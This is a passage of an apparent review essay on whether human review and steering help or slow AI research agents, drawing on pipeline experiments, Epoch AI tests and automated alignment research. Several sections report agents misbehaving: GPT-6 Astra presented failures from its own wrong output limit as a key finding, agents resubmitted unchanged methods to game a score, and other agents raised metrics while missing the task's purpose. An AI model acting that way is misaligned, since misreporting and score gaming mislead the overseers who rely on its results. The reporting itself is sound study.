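Merali's figure of 4.35 would not carry over to AI researchers, because a more skilled person could improve stronger models. The relation behind it probably would, because anyone who can overrule an AI will lower its average score if they are less accurate than it is and can't tell when they are wrong. The pooled experiments suggest that working together should raise quality on tasks where leading researchers are still better than agents, though it may lower quality on tasks where agents have overtaken them.

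Expertise doesn't reliably prevent people from overruling an AI too often. In an earlier study, professional radiologists didn't overrate their own judgement but gave the AI's advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues contrast these radiologists with the amateurs in their own study, and suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. Overrating one's own judgement or underrating the AI's advice can lead a person to reject a correct answer.

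Researchers who can measure their results have an advantage over Merali's participants, who had to judge for themselves whether a report was good. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for training a model, and anyone could see whether it ran faster. METR gave some of them Claude Fable 5 and others the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the better model led to better results. But people worked in both groups, so the difference doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have done better without them. Testing that would take trials that switch human steps on and off within a research pipeline.

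The incentive problem will probably carry over more fully than the scores, because it arises when errors are rare and effort goes unseen, rather than from a lack of skill. Expert attention is also more expensive. A senior researcher who has approved 200 sound experiments in a row will probably check the next one less carefully, and a company that measures only approval speed will not notice.

Selective referral is harder to transfer to AI research. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust the AI's probabilities because they had thousands of statements with known answers, but a research team has few past cases that show how often an agent is right when it is 90% sure of an explanation. The rule also gives no protection against confident mistakes, because it doesn't send confident cases to the reviewer. A team could also send people a random sample of those cases. This would slow the work somewhat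 and might look like a penalty when measured by average accuracy, but it would give people a chance to find errors that the agent had not flagged.

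## The same research pipeline run with and without human steps

The most direct way to measure a capability penalty is to run one pipeline several times on the same topics and change only what people do. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with a system that turns a machine learning research idea into a finished paper. Their experiment covers steering and review, two of the four human roles.

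The pipeline has 23 stages. Agents search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run experiments, repair code that fails, and write up the results. Three agents with different roles debate the hypotheses and, later, the results. A program also keeps a list of every number the experiments produced and rejects any paper whose abstract or results contain a number that isn't on it.

The researchers ran 10 topics at seven levels of human involvement. At the most successful level, the system received expert advice at six stages: choosing the literature, forming hypotheses, designing the experiment, analysing the results, drafting the paper and checking its final quality. At another level it received advice only at the three stages before the experiment, and at another only at the three after it. Each valid paper received a score from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as acceptance.

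| Human involvement | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean quality | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers from 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Advice before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Advice after the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Advice at six chosen stages | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
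| Review at the boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Approval at all 23 stages | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates, which cover only valid papers. Mean quality improved at every level of human involvement, so the penalty by that measure was negative. Quality rose by 3.24 points, from 4.03 to 7.27, with targeted advice at six stages, but by only 1.16 points with approval at every stage.

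Early and late advice fixed different problems. On one topic, early advice cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60, which the system could finish within its budget. But a system can still overstate the results of a well-designed experiment. Late advice kept the claims in line with the measurements, but it couldn't supply missing measurements.

### Eight methods with identical results

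One topic shows what a person can add when every automatic step appears to work. The system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly training it on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. Without human help, the system tested eight methods, and all eight gave an error of exactly zero. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the system still wrote a complete paper about them. The paper passed the number check because the zeros were real outputs of the experiment, and it scored 4.0.

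In the version with six interventions, the advice was to confirm that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one would fit into the available time, and that the paper claimed nothing beyond the recorded measurements. The system compared nine methods, found differences between them and described the run's limits. The run scored 8.0.

The autonomous system had already detected the problem, but nothing forced it to act on the warning. A programmer could fix this failure with a rule that stops a run when all its results match. Such a rule would add almost no time, so the case doesn't show that this pipeline will always need a person at that point. But it illustrates why someone has to notice a new kind of failure before anyone can write a rule for it.

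### How much of the gain to believe

The human interventions in this experiment were scripts that gave the system experts' advice at set points. No live reviewer had to read an unfamiliar result, decide what was wrong and write a reply. Fatigue and distraction could not affect the interventions during a run, so the gain of 3.24 points is probably closer to what an excellent reviewer could achieve than to what an ordinary one would.

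Chance may also account for some of the differences, since each average is based on only 6 to 10 papers. The weak result for approval at every stage is especially hard to explain. According to Liu and colleagues, every version received the same advice at the stages it covered, and the 23 approvals covered all six of the stages that mattered most. They suggest that the extra approvals added noise. But an approval that changes nothing shouldn't lower a paper's score by two points, so either the advice differed in practice or chance had a large effect. Liu and colleagues also count 6 and 23 interventions in one place and 19 and 29 in another, so the amount of help is uncertain.

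The researchers used their own quality scale, and the scores of 4.0 and 8.0 in the cross-validation case come from the pipeline's own quality check. The benefit of human help was smaller in a larger test covering 25 topics, where two AI reviewers graded the code, its execution and the analysis, but not a finished paper. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose from 0.596 without human help to 0.648 with it. Code quality barely changed, while the score for analysing results rose from 0.442 to 0.523.

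Liu and colleagues also ran the autonomous version three times on each topic and kept the best paper, which raised its mean score to 5.62. That closes about half of the gap to the version with six interventions and beats the version with approval at every stage. A run costs $3 to $15, so two more runs cost far less than an expert's attention. However, only 3 of the 10 selected papers reached the acceptance score, compared with 7 for the version with expert advice. A company would also need a reliable way to tell which of the three attempts was best.

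The same experiments show how a useful check can look like a penalty in the scores. When the researchers removed the program that checks numbers, accepted papers rose from 3 to 5. They inspected those five and found that three contained numbers no experiment had produced. A human reviewer who blocked the same papers would also have lowered the acceptance rate.

### Separating human gates from fixed data handling

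Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human gates with far more runs and with human graders. Their pipeline, HLER, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write social science papers from existing datasets. This work is open-ended because no program can score whether a paper has shown that one thing causes another.

The main experiment had 200 runs. In half of them, agents wrote their own code for preparing and analysing the data, and moved from stage to stage without stopping. In the other half, fixed programs handled the data and the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Three experts then graded the results without knowing which version had produced them.

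Critical failures fell from 72% of runs in the unrestricted version to 16% in the restricted one. Invented references and facts were the main fault in 21 unrestricted runs and 3 restricted runs. Papers that misreported their own results fell from 18 to 3, and questions that were unanswerable with the data fell from 17 to 4.

Those figures can't show how much the people contributed, because the gates and the fixed programs came together. The researchers therefore ran an ablation on two of the datasets, with 20 runs in each of four conditions:

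| Failure rate | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 20% | 35% |
| Agents write their own data code | 45% | 70% |

Gates reduced failures by 15 percentage points when fixed programs handled the data, and by 25 points when agents wrote the code. Fixed programs reduced failures more, by 25 points with gates and 35 without. So a team that had to choose one should probably choose the programs, which don't need anyone's attention during a run.

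The evidence for the gates is also weaker than the evidence for the fixed programs. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 without. If gates had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. With the fixed programs, 11 runs failed, and without them, 23 did. If the fixed programs had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 75.

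The definition of failure also favours the gates. If a person refused to approve a flawed paper, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success because the flaw went no further. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad research from spreading, but a reviewer who rejected every paper would have had a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35% of the runs with gates still lacked a credible argument about cause and effect, more than twice the overall failure rate of 16%. The gates therefore made the output safer to rely on, but they did not increase the number of good papers by as much as the headline figures suggest.

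In one of these runs, the pipeline tried to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. The comparison is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a fixed statistical test showed that they weren't. Early drafts played down the problem. The system treated it as a reason not to publish only after repeated automated reviews, and a person then refused to approve the paper.

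Giving the model more information can sometimes replace a person. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an earlier study of the same system, compared research questions that the model proposed with and without a description of the dataset. With the description, 69 of 79 questions (87%) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) without it. The researchers assessed all the proposed questions, including those a person would later turn down, so the human gate did not cause this improvement.

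### When a gate deserves attention

Gates and fixed programs together helped most on the least familiar data, a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. On a well-known modern survey of older Chinese people, failures fell from 64% to 20%. Zhu and colleagues expected this pattern because a language model has probably seen little about the register. Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and the largest fall can't be attributed to the gates alone.

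They also offer a model of how a researcher should divide a fixed amount of attention between an approval gate and general supervision of the workflow. The best share for the gate is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{\psi_A}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\chi\, n\, \psi_A}{\psi_Z}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces, and $\chi$ describes how closely their quality clusters. The productivity of attention is $\psi_A$ at the gate and $\psi_Z$ in general supervision. With $\chi = 2$, $\psi_A = 2$ and $\psi_Z = 4$, the best workflow puts 69% of the researcher's attention at the gate if the agent produces four candidates. If it produces only one, the formula gives zero, and the best workflow has no gate.

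The model can help a team decide where to put a reviewer, but it can't establish whether a reviewer causes a penalty. It assumes that attention always improves quality and leaves out the time machines spend waiting. Even the version without a gate has a person supervising the workflow.

### Karpathy's loop and five minutes of steering

The best-known argument for removing people comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. In March 2026 he described a system called autoresearch, in which an agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment and checks whether a single score has improved. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

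Karpathy had spent months tuning his training setup by hand, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. In one night, the agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that affected one another. He concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective score exists. He thinks models are still worse at work that is harder to measure.

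In this kind of task, waiting for human approval can take longer than the experiments themselves. The agent finished an experiment about every four minutes, so a five-minute approval after each one would have added 58 hours to a 48-hour run. The reviewer would have had little to add, since the score already showed which changes had worked. But Karpathy compared his own tuning with that of an agent that took over from him, which doesn't show whether an agent left alone does better than one that a person occasionally redirects.

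Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a small test of that question. Prolific sells access to human research participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people are useful. It ran Karpathy's loop with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent and asked the agent to improve how a small language model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The score was the share of unseen pairs on which the trained model preferred the answer labelled as better. The score is defined so that an untrained model gets 0.5.

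The agent ran for eight hours and made 50 attempts, five of which failed before they started. It adjusted learning rates and other settings, but its final version scored 0.492, slightly worse than with no training. It had once reached 0.508 but couldn't reproduce the result. After its tenth experiment, it noted that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, might be worth trying, but it never followed this up in the remaining 40.

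A researcher then opened a conversation with the same model, showed it the results and asked it to assess them and propose something new. The model suggested LoRA and a cleaner selection of training pairs, then wrote and ran the code. The new version scored 0.628, and a follow-up the model proposed on its own scored 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on guidance and suggested neither method.

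Prolific also asked 305 people to compare answers from the different models, which produced 1,507 judgements. The best model from the autonomous loop beat the untrained model 52.1% of the time, which is within the range of chance. The two models from the conversation beat it 66.4% and 59.7% of the time, both clearly better than chance. The model that won 59.7% of the time had the higher automatic score, though people had no clear preference when they compared the two directly. The score came from GPT-4's labels, and Prolific suggests that past a certain point it rewarded resemblance to GPT-4 more than answers that people liked.

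The task had a fast automatic score, so it was the kind of work Karpathy wants to remove people from. The score let the agent compare small changes but didn't lead it to try a different approach. The five minutes of steering added about 1% to the length of an eight-hour run.

This was a single run, however, and the presence of a person was not the only difference between the conversation and the loop. The conversation also began after the agent had gathered results from all its experiments, and it allowed further training runs. Prolific did not run a second loop with the same extra time, or send the same request automatically. The request was general enough that a program could probably send it every 20 experiments. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from interrupting the search, and the person would not be needed.

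### Placement and amount

Prolific concludes that where humans give input matters more than how much effort they put in. The AutoResearchClaw results partly support this, because advice at six chosen stages beat both 8 and 23 interventions. But three of its versions allow a cleaner comparison, because each had three interventions and they differed only in where those fell. Their mean scores were 4.28, 5.03 and 5.08, so moving the interventions changed the mean by at most 0.8 points, while going from three interventions to the six chosen ones added more than two points.

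The amount of help therefore also seems to matter, until it covers both the design of the experiment and the claims drawn from it. Beyond that, there is no sign in these results that more approvals improve the paper, and each one can still delay it. A team would do better to place reviewers where the automatic checks miss errors than to set a target number of approvals.

Human judgement may be most valuable before the pipeline starts. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) argues that people should keep deciding which scientific conjecture deserves sustained computing time, because ideas that agents select often disappoint when tested. The experiments above don't test that claim directly, because even in the versions without human steps, people had already chosen the topics for AutoResearchClaw, the datasets for HLER and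 the score for Prolific's loop.

### Pipelines that did as well or better alone

Human involvement lowered some scores in SAGA, a system that designs molecules, materials and DNA sequences (Du, Yu and colleagues, *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, 2025). One part of the system searches for designs that score well on a set of goals. Another examines the results and changes the goals, for example by adding a measure of stability when the best designs look unstable. The researchers ran SAGA with scientists helping to analyse results and choose goals, with scientists commenting only on the analysis, and with no scientists involved.

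For very hard materials, the autonomous version did about as well as the other versions on all five measures. For DNA sequences meant to switch on genes in a type of liver cell, it targeted the right cells about as well, and its designs were more varied and more stable. Human involvement therefore carried a capability penalty on variety and stability, but feedback from scientists improved other biological properties of the sequences.

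SAGA also anticipated some of the experts' concerns. While designing antibiotics on its own, it found that many of its best candidates contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly, so it wrote a new score to penalise them. Experts later confirmed that the score was correct. A reviewer adds little when the system already detects the problems the reviewer would have raised. But the comparisons between the versions rely largely on computer predictions of how a design would behave, and a design that scores well on those can still fail in a laboratory.

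*PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between a successful autonomous run and one with human guidance. An AI judge gave the autonomous paper 6.5 out of 10 overall and the guided one 7.0, although the researchers describe the result as a tie at 7.0. The two papers were on different topics, so the half-point difference means very little. Another autonomous run stalled before producing any measurements, and its draft scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that human guidance mainly improves the weakest runs.

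That explanation fits AutoResearchClaw's cross-validation case, where human help rescued an experiment that had gone wrong. It also suggests that teams could save people's time by calling on them only when a run stalls. Those runs can be hard to recognise, because eight identical results in a well-written paper are easier to overlook than a missing result. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of such systems, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that more automation can hide failures without removing them. They consider collaboration under human control the most reliable arrangement.

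### Time at the gates

The studies above measured output quality but not how long the pipeline waited for people. Zhu and colleagues report that a run takes 20 to 25 minutes, which allows a rough estimate using the break-even rule for review. When fixed programs handled the data, 80% of runs with gates avoided failure, compared with 65% of runs without them. If a team could recognise and repeat failed runs without extra work, the gates would save time only if they added less than about five minutes to a run. A person who had to open the file, read the paper and think about it would probably take longer.

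But recognising a failed run took work, because three experts had to grade every paper. If three results in a row have to be sound and failures stay hidden until the end, the chance of success is 51% with gates and 27% without, and the gates save time if they add less than about 19 minutes to each run. Both estimates favour the gates, because they count a rejected paper as a success.

*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Meta, comes closest to measuring the time people spend. It describes agents that develop the company's recommendation models, where one research cycle often takes three to seven days. Researchers used to spend hours or days of hands-on work on each idea. Now a person spends only minutes reviewing the choice of idea and the finished code, and the agents do the rest. A researcher can handle more than a dozen ideas in the time one used to take.

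The fully autonomous mode skips both checkpoints. This saves the remaining minutes but risks spending days of training on a weak idea, so the team prefers it only for low-risk ideas and models already familiar to the agents. Li and colleagues did not run the same ideas in both modes, and they did not report how often the checkpoints stopped a bad one.

If the system had to wait 12 hours at each of the two checkpoints for someone to arrive at work, the cycle would be a day, or 14% to 33%, longer, though the system can work on other ideas in the meantime. The same two waits would slow Karpathy's loop far more, because an experiment there takes four minutes.

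The Meta system also shows why a team might need to restore its human checkpoints. The agents keep notes on past errors, and over 20 cycles with one model, serious operational repairs fell from 4 per cycle to 1.3. Then the underlying model changed, and five cycles in a row needed repairs because the old notes no longer fitted the new hardware and software. After the agents learned the new setup, repairs fell to 0.5 per cycle. Six ideas that had improved the old model also failed on the new one. A company that had removed its reviewers because of the good results before the change would have had none when the agents' experience was least reliable.

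## Agents working alone compared with human researchers

Some studies leave agents to do a whole project by themselves and then compare the result with human work. Most of them can't measure a capability penalty, because they have no version in which a person steers, but they do limit how large it can be. If the agents alone score $a$ on a scale from $m$ to $M$, the score with human involvement must also lie between $m$ and $M$, so

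$$a - M \le \text{penalty} \le a - m$$

The higher agents score on a task when working alone, the less people can improve the result and the more they could worsen it.

### Two unpublished research questions

Agents have scored near the bottom on open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The first question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector that signals when a certain kind of model for data tables becomes less accurate on new data.

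An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and separate credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as they would for the conference. The personality paper got 2, so human steering could have lowered its grade by at most one point but raised it by up to four. The detector paper got 1, the lowest grade, so steering could only have raised it, by up to five points.

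The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents struggled when their first ideas didn't work. Those ideas were reasonable, and the graders recognised them as similar to their own early approaches. But the personality agent settled on one method after five of the 42 hours it had set aside for exploration. The detector agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It used the remaining time, more than 100 hours, to write a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind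 could exist. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

An AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in every round and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, including that the data was hand-picked. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again, although both had spent less than half of their model budget. As with the eight identical results in AutoResearchClaw, the problem was detected but nothing made the agent act on it. A person who only repeated the AI reviewer's comments might have achieved just as little. Someone who told the agent on the first day to drop the artificial data might have achieved a lot, but the study didn't test this.

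Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. This model improved on the first run by finding real data to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. Its paper also made no new contribution. The first result was therefore probably not specific to one model or one piece of software.

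Two questions are a very small sample. The graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have preferred their own approach. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. These problems are unlikely to explain the gap between a score of 1 and an acceptance, but they could matter in closer cases. Nobody graded the human papers on the same scale, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a standard but not how far they fell short of the researchers.

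### Everyday research work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models of October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output.

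GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer could have found the error in minutes by asking why so many answers were blank, but the write-up alone would have misled a reader who didn't ask.

A second round in November had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to stay with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace human reviewers with AI.

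On these tasks, removing the reviewer would let substandard work through. But Epoch's choice of tasks also favours people. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. If tasks leave the test once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that still need a person. The result doesn't show what share of Epoch's work these remaining tasks make up.

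### Ten failures that a program can score

Agents look far stronger when their work has a numerical score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and checked the score. Agents also had access to each other's results.

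Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. A method scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve, or if it significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

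The best methods closed the least of the gap for flattery (26%) and the most for exploiting loopholes in a task (96%). They closed 82% for deception, so human steering could have added at most 18 points to that score. For every type of failure, the methods also improved results on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. A team of five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the agents also need chips for training.

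The comparison was very uneven, because the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with some random error, the highest score would be more than two and a half standard errors too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It shows that an agent with 150 tries beats a person with one, but not that the agents have better ideas. The advantage matters to a company because it can buy 150 tries cheaply.

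The same study tested steering more directly. The researchers compared 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction with 30 new runs that started from a human idea, which the agent had to try first and could then change or abandon. Both groups reached similar scores, so a human starting point brought neither a clear penalty nor a clear benefit. The human input was a single suggestion at the start, so the result doesn't show the effect of a person watching the scores and redirecting the work later, as Prolific's researcher did.

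People still decided what the agents worked on. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, selected and validated the benchmarks, and set the rules against copying from stronger models or using test data. They propose that people keep building the benchmarks while agents search for methods. frmsaul (2026) likewise argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that researchers still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

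Agents' work can be wasted if they are given a poor metric to optimise. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which agents often raised a score while missing the purpose of the task. Each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a method that the study reported.

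The agents' methods may also be useful for deployed models. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent was optimising for this audit, and Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten failures.

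An earlier project gave a similar result on the single problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000.

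### What "no human input" means in mathematics

Proofs are the clearest example of a result that can be checked, and in autumn 2026 some researchers reported proofs to which people had contributed almost nothing. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* addresses the famous logic problem of deciding whether a long list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Most experts had believed that the time needed by any method would grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input.

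In a November paper, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song described a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Scott Aaronson reports on his blog that they credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

Both descriptions show that a model can find a first-rate idea without steering, so a person could have added very little to the discovery in these two cases. But computer scientists had singled out both problems as important decades earlier, and the models had learned from human mathematics. Khanna and colleagues reviewed the proof only after the model had found the ideas, so their review couldn't slow the discovery. We also can't infer a model's success rate from two solved problems without knowing how many others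 it tried.

Human input can also be hard to see. A post in *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, recounts a dispute over a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague had worked on the problem for a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. When OpenAI researchers told him that an internal model had produced a proof, he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. If a model had learned from such drafts, it would be misleading to say that its proof had no human input, even if no one helped it during the run.

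### Judging which research is worth doing

Old open problems have a reputation for being important, but most research ideas don't, so someone has to decide which deserve time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could do this for AI safety. Ten researchers scored research proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and models have to pick the same one.

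Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Some models changed their stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so this skill has not simply improved along with mathematical ability.

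Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement among the researchers by keeping the clearest cases. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, as a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* pointed out. At an approval gate for ordinary proposals, a single reviewer who read that quickly might reject ideas that the next reviewer would have approved, in which case the gate would cause delay and add little information.

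Agreement with the raters also doesn't show that a model was right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results. A model with better judgement than the raters would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The models' sensitivity to the order of the proposals is a clearer flaw, since sound judgement wouldn't depend on order.

Models do much better at a related skill, designing experiments for a problem that someone else has chosen. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separated this skill from coding ability by having the same coding agent carry out the experiments that each model designed. Measured by the computing needed to reach a given score, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the model was more efficient even at the lower end. This is a fairer comparison than the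 one with 30 untested ideas, because at least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks and the best attempt counted.

### Does the gap follow checkability?

The obvious explanation for these results is that agents do well when a program can check the answer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). All three took part in the study of the two unpublished questions, so the essay isn't independent support for it.

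Such a gap would make sense, because an automatic score helps in training, as it did for R1-Zero, and also lets a working agent try 150 methods and keep the best. In the studies above, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both the two unpublished questions and the ten alignment failures, so its very different results must come from the tasks, the set-up or the standard of comparison.

The two studies held the agents to very different standards. On the alignment failures, the agents competed with ideas that people had developed in a day and never tested, while on the unpublished questions, graders compared their work with papers that had taken months. If the studies had swapped standards, the gap between their results would have been smaller and might have disappeared.

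Checkability also doesn't explain some of the details. A program can measure how often a detector raises a correct alarm, so the agent on that project had scores to guide it, but it still gave up too early. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they learned, but didn't improve. *ResearchGym* (2026) uses only AI research tasks with objective scores, and found that the best agents produced strong results only occasionally. A score seems to help most when it arrives quickly and each small change can affect it, as in the half-hour training runs.

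There are also exceptions in the other direction, where models do well on work that no program can check the way it checks a proof. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies in political economy than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Together with *TasteVal*, this suggests that agents' success depends instead on whether they are given the question or have to choose it. The two unpublished questions don't fit this pattern, however, because the agents were given the questions and still failed.

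The checkability explanation would be much less plausible if agents earned acceptances on a larger set of unpublished questions without an automatic score to guide them, or if they kept losing to experts on tasks with fast and reliable scores. It would also look weaker if models began to judge proposals well without special training. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of that skill, with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' ratings of their soundness.

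The most informative experiment would give agents and people the same question, time and computing, and vary only whether they can see a score. If the agents' advantage vanished without the score, that would show it came from being able to check their work. Another group of agents, with no score but with a person who could tell them to start over, would show whether human steering can replace the score. That matters most in research where errors are hard to see. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous AI system is safe, even without intending to deceive anyone.

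## Robot laboratories in chemistry, materials and biology

The agents in the earlier experiments mostly worked on software, where a result can arrive within minutes and a pause for human approval can take longer than the experiment. In chemistry and biology, powders have to bake and crystals have to grow, no matter how quickly someone decides what to try next. Automated laboratories therefore show the penalty for human involvement when experiments are slow. One of them also prompted a long dispute over results that machines had produced and interpreted without expert checking.

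### How a self-driving laboratory chooses experiments

A self-driving laboratory connects robots to a program that uses each result to choose the next experiment. In the cycle King describes, the program selects an experiment and translates it into instructions for the equipment. Robots carry out the experiment, instruments measure the outcome, and the program updates its model and selects again.

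Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, call Bayesian optimisation the most widely used method for choosing the next experiment. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes the method's two parts. A surrogate model, a statistical stand-in for the real experiment, predicts the result of each possible recipe and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a score, and the laboratory tries the highest-scoring recipe.

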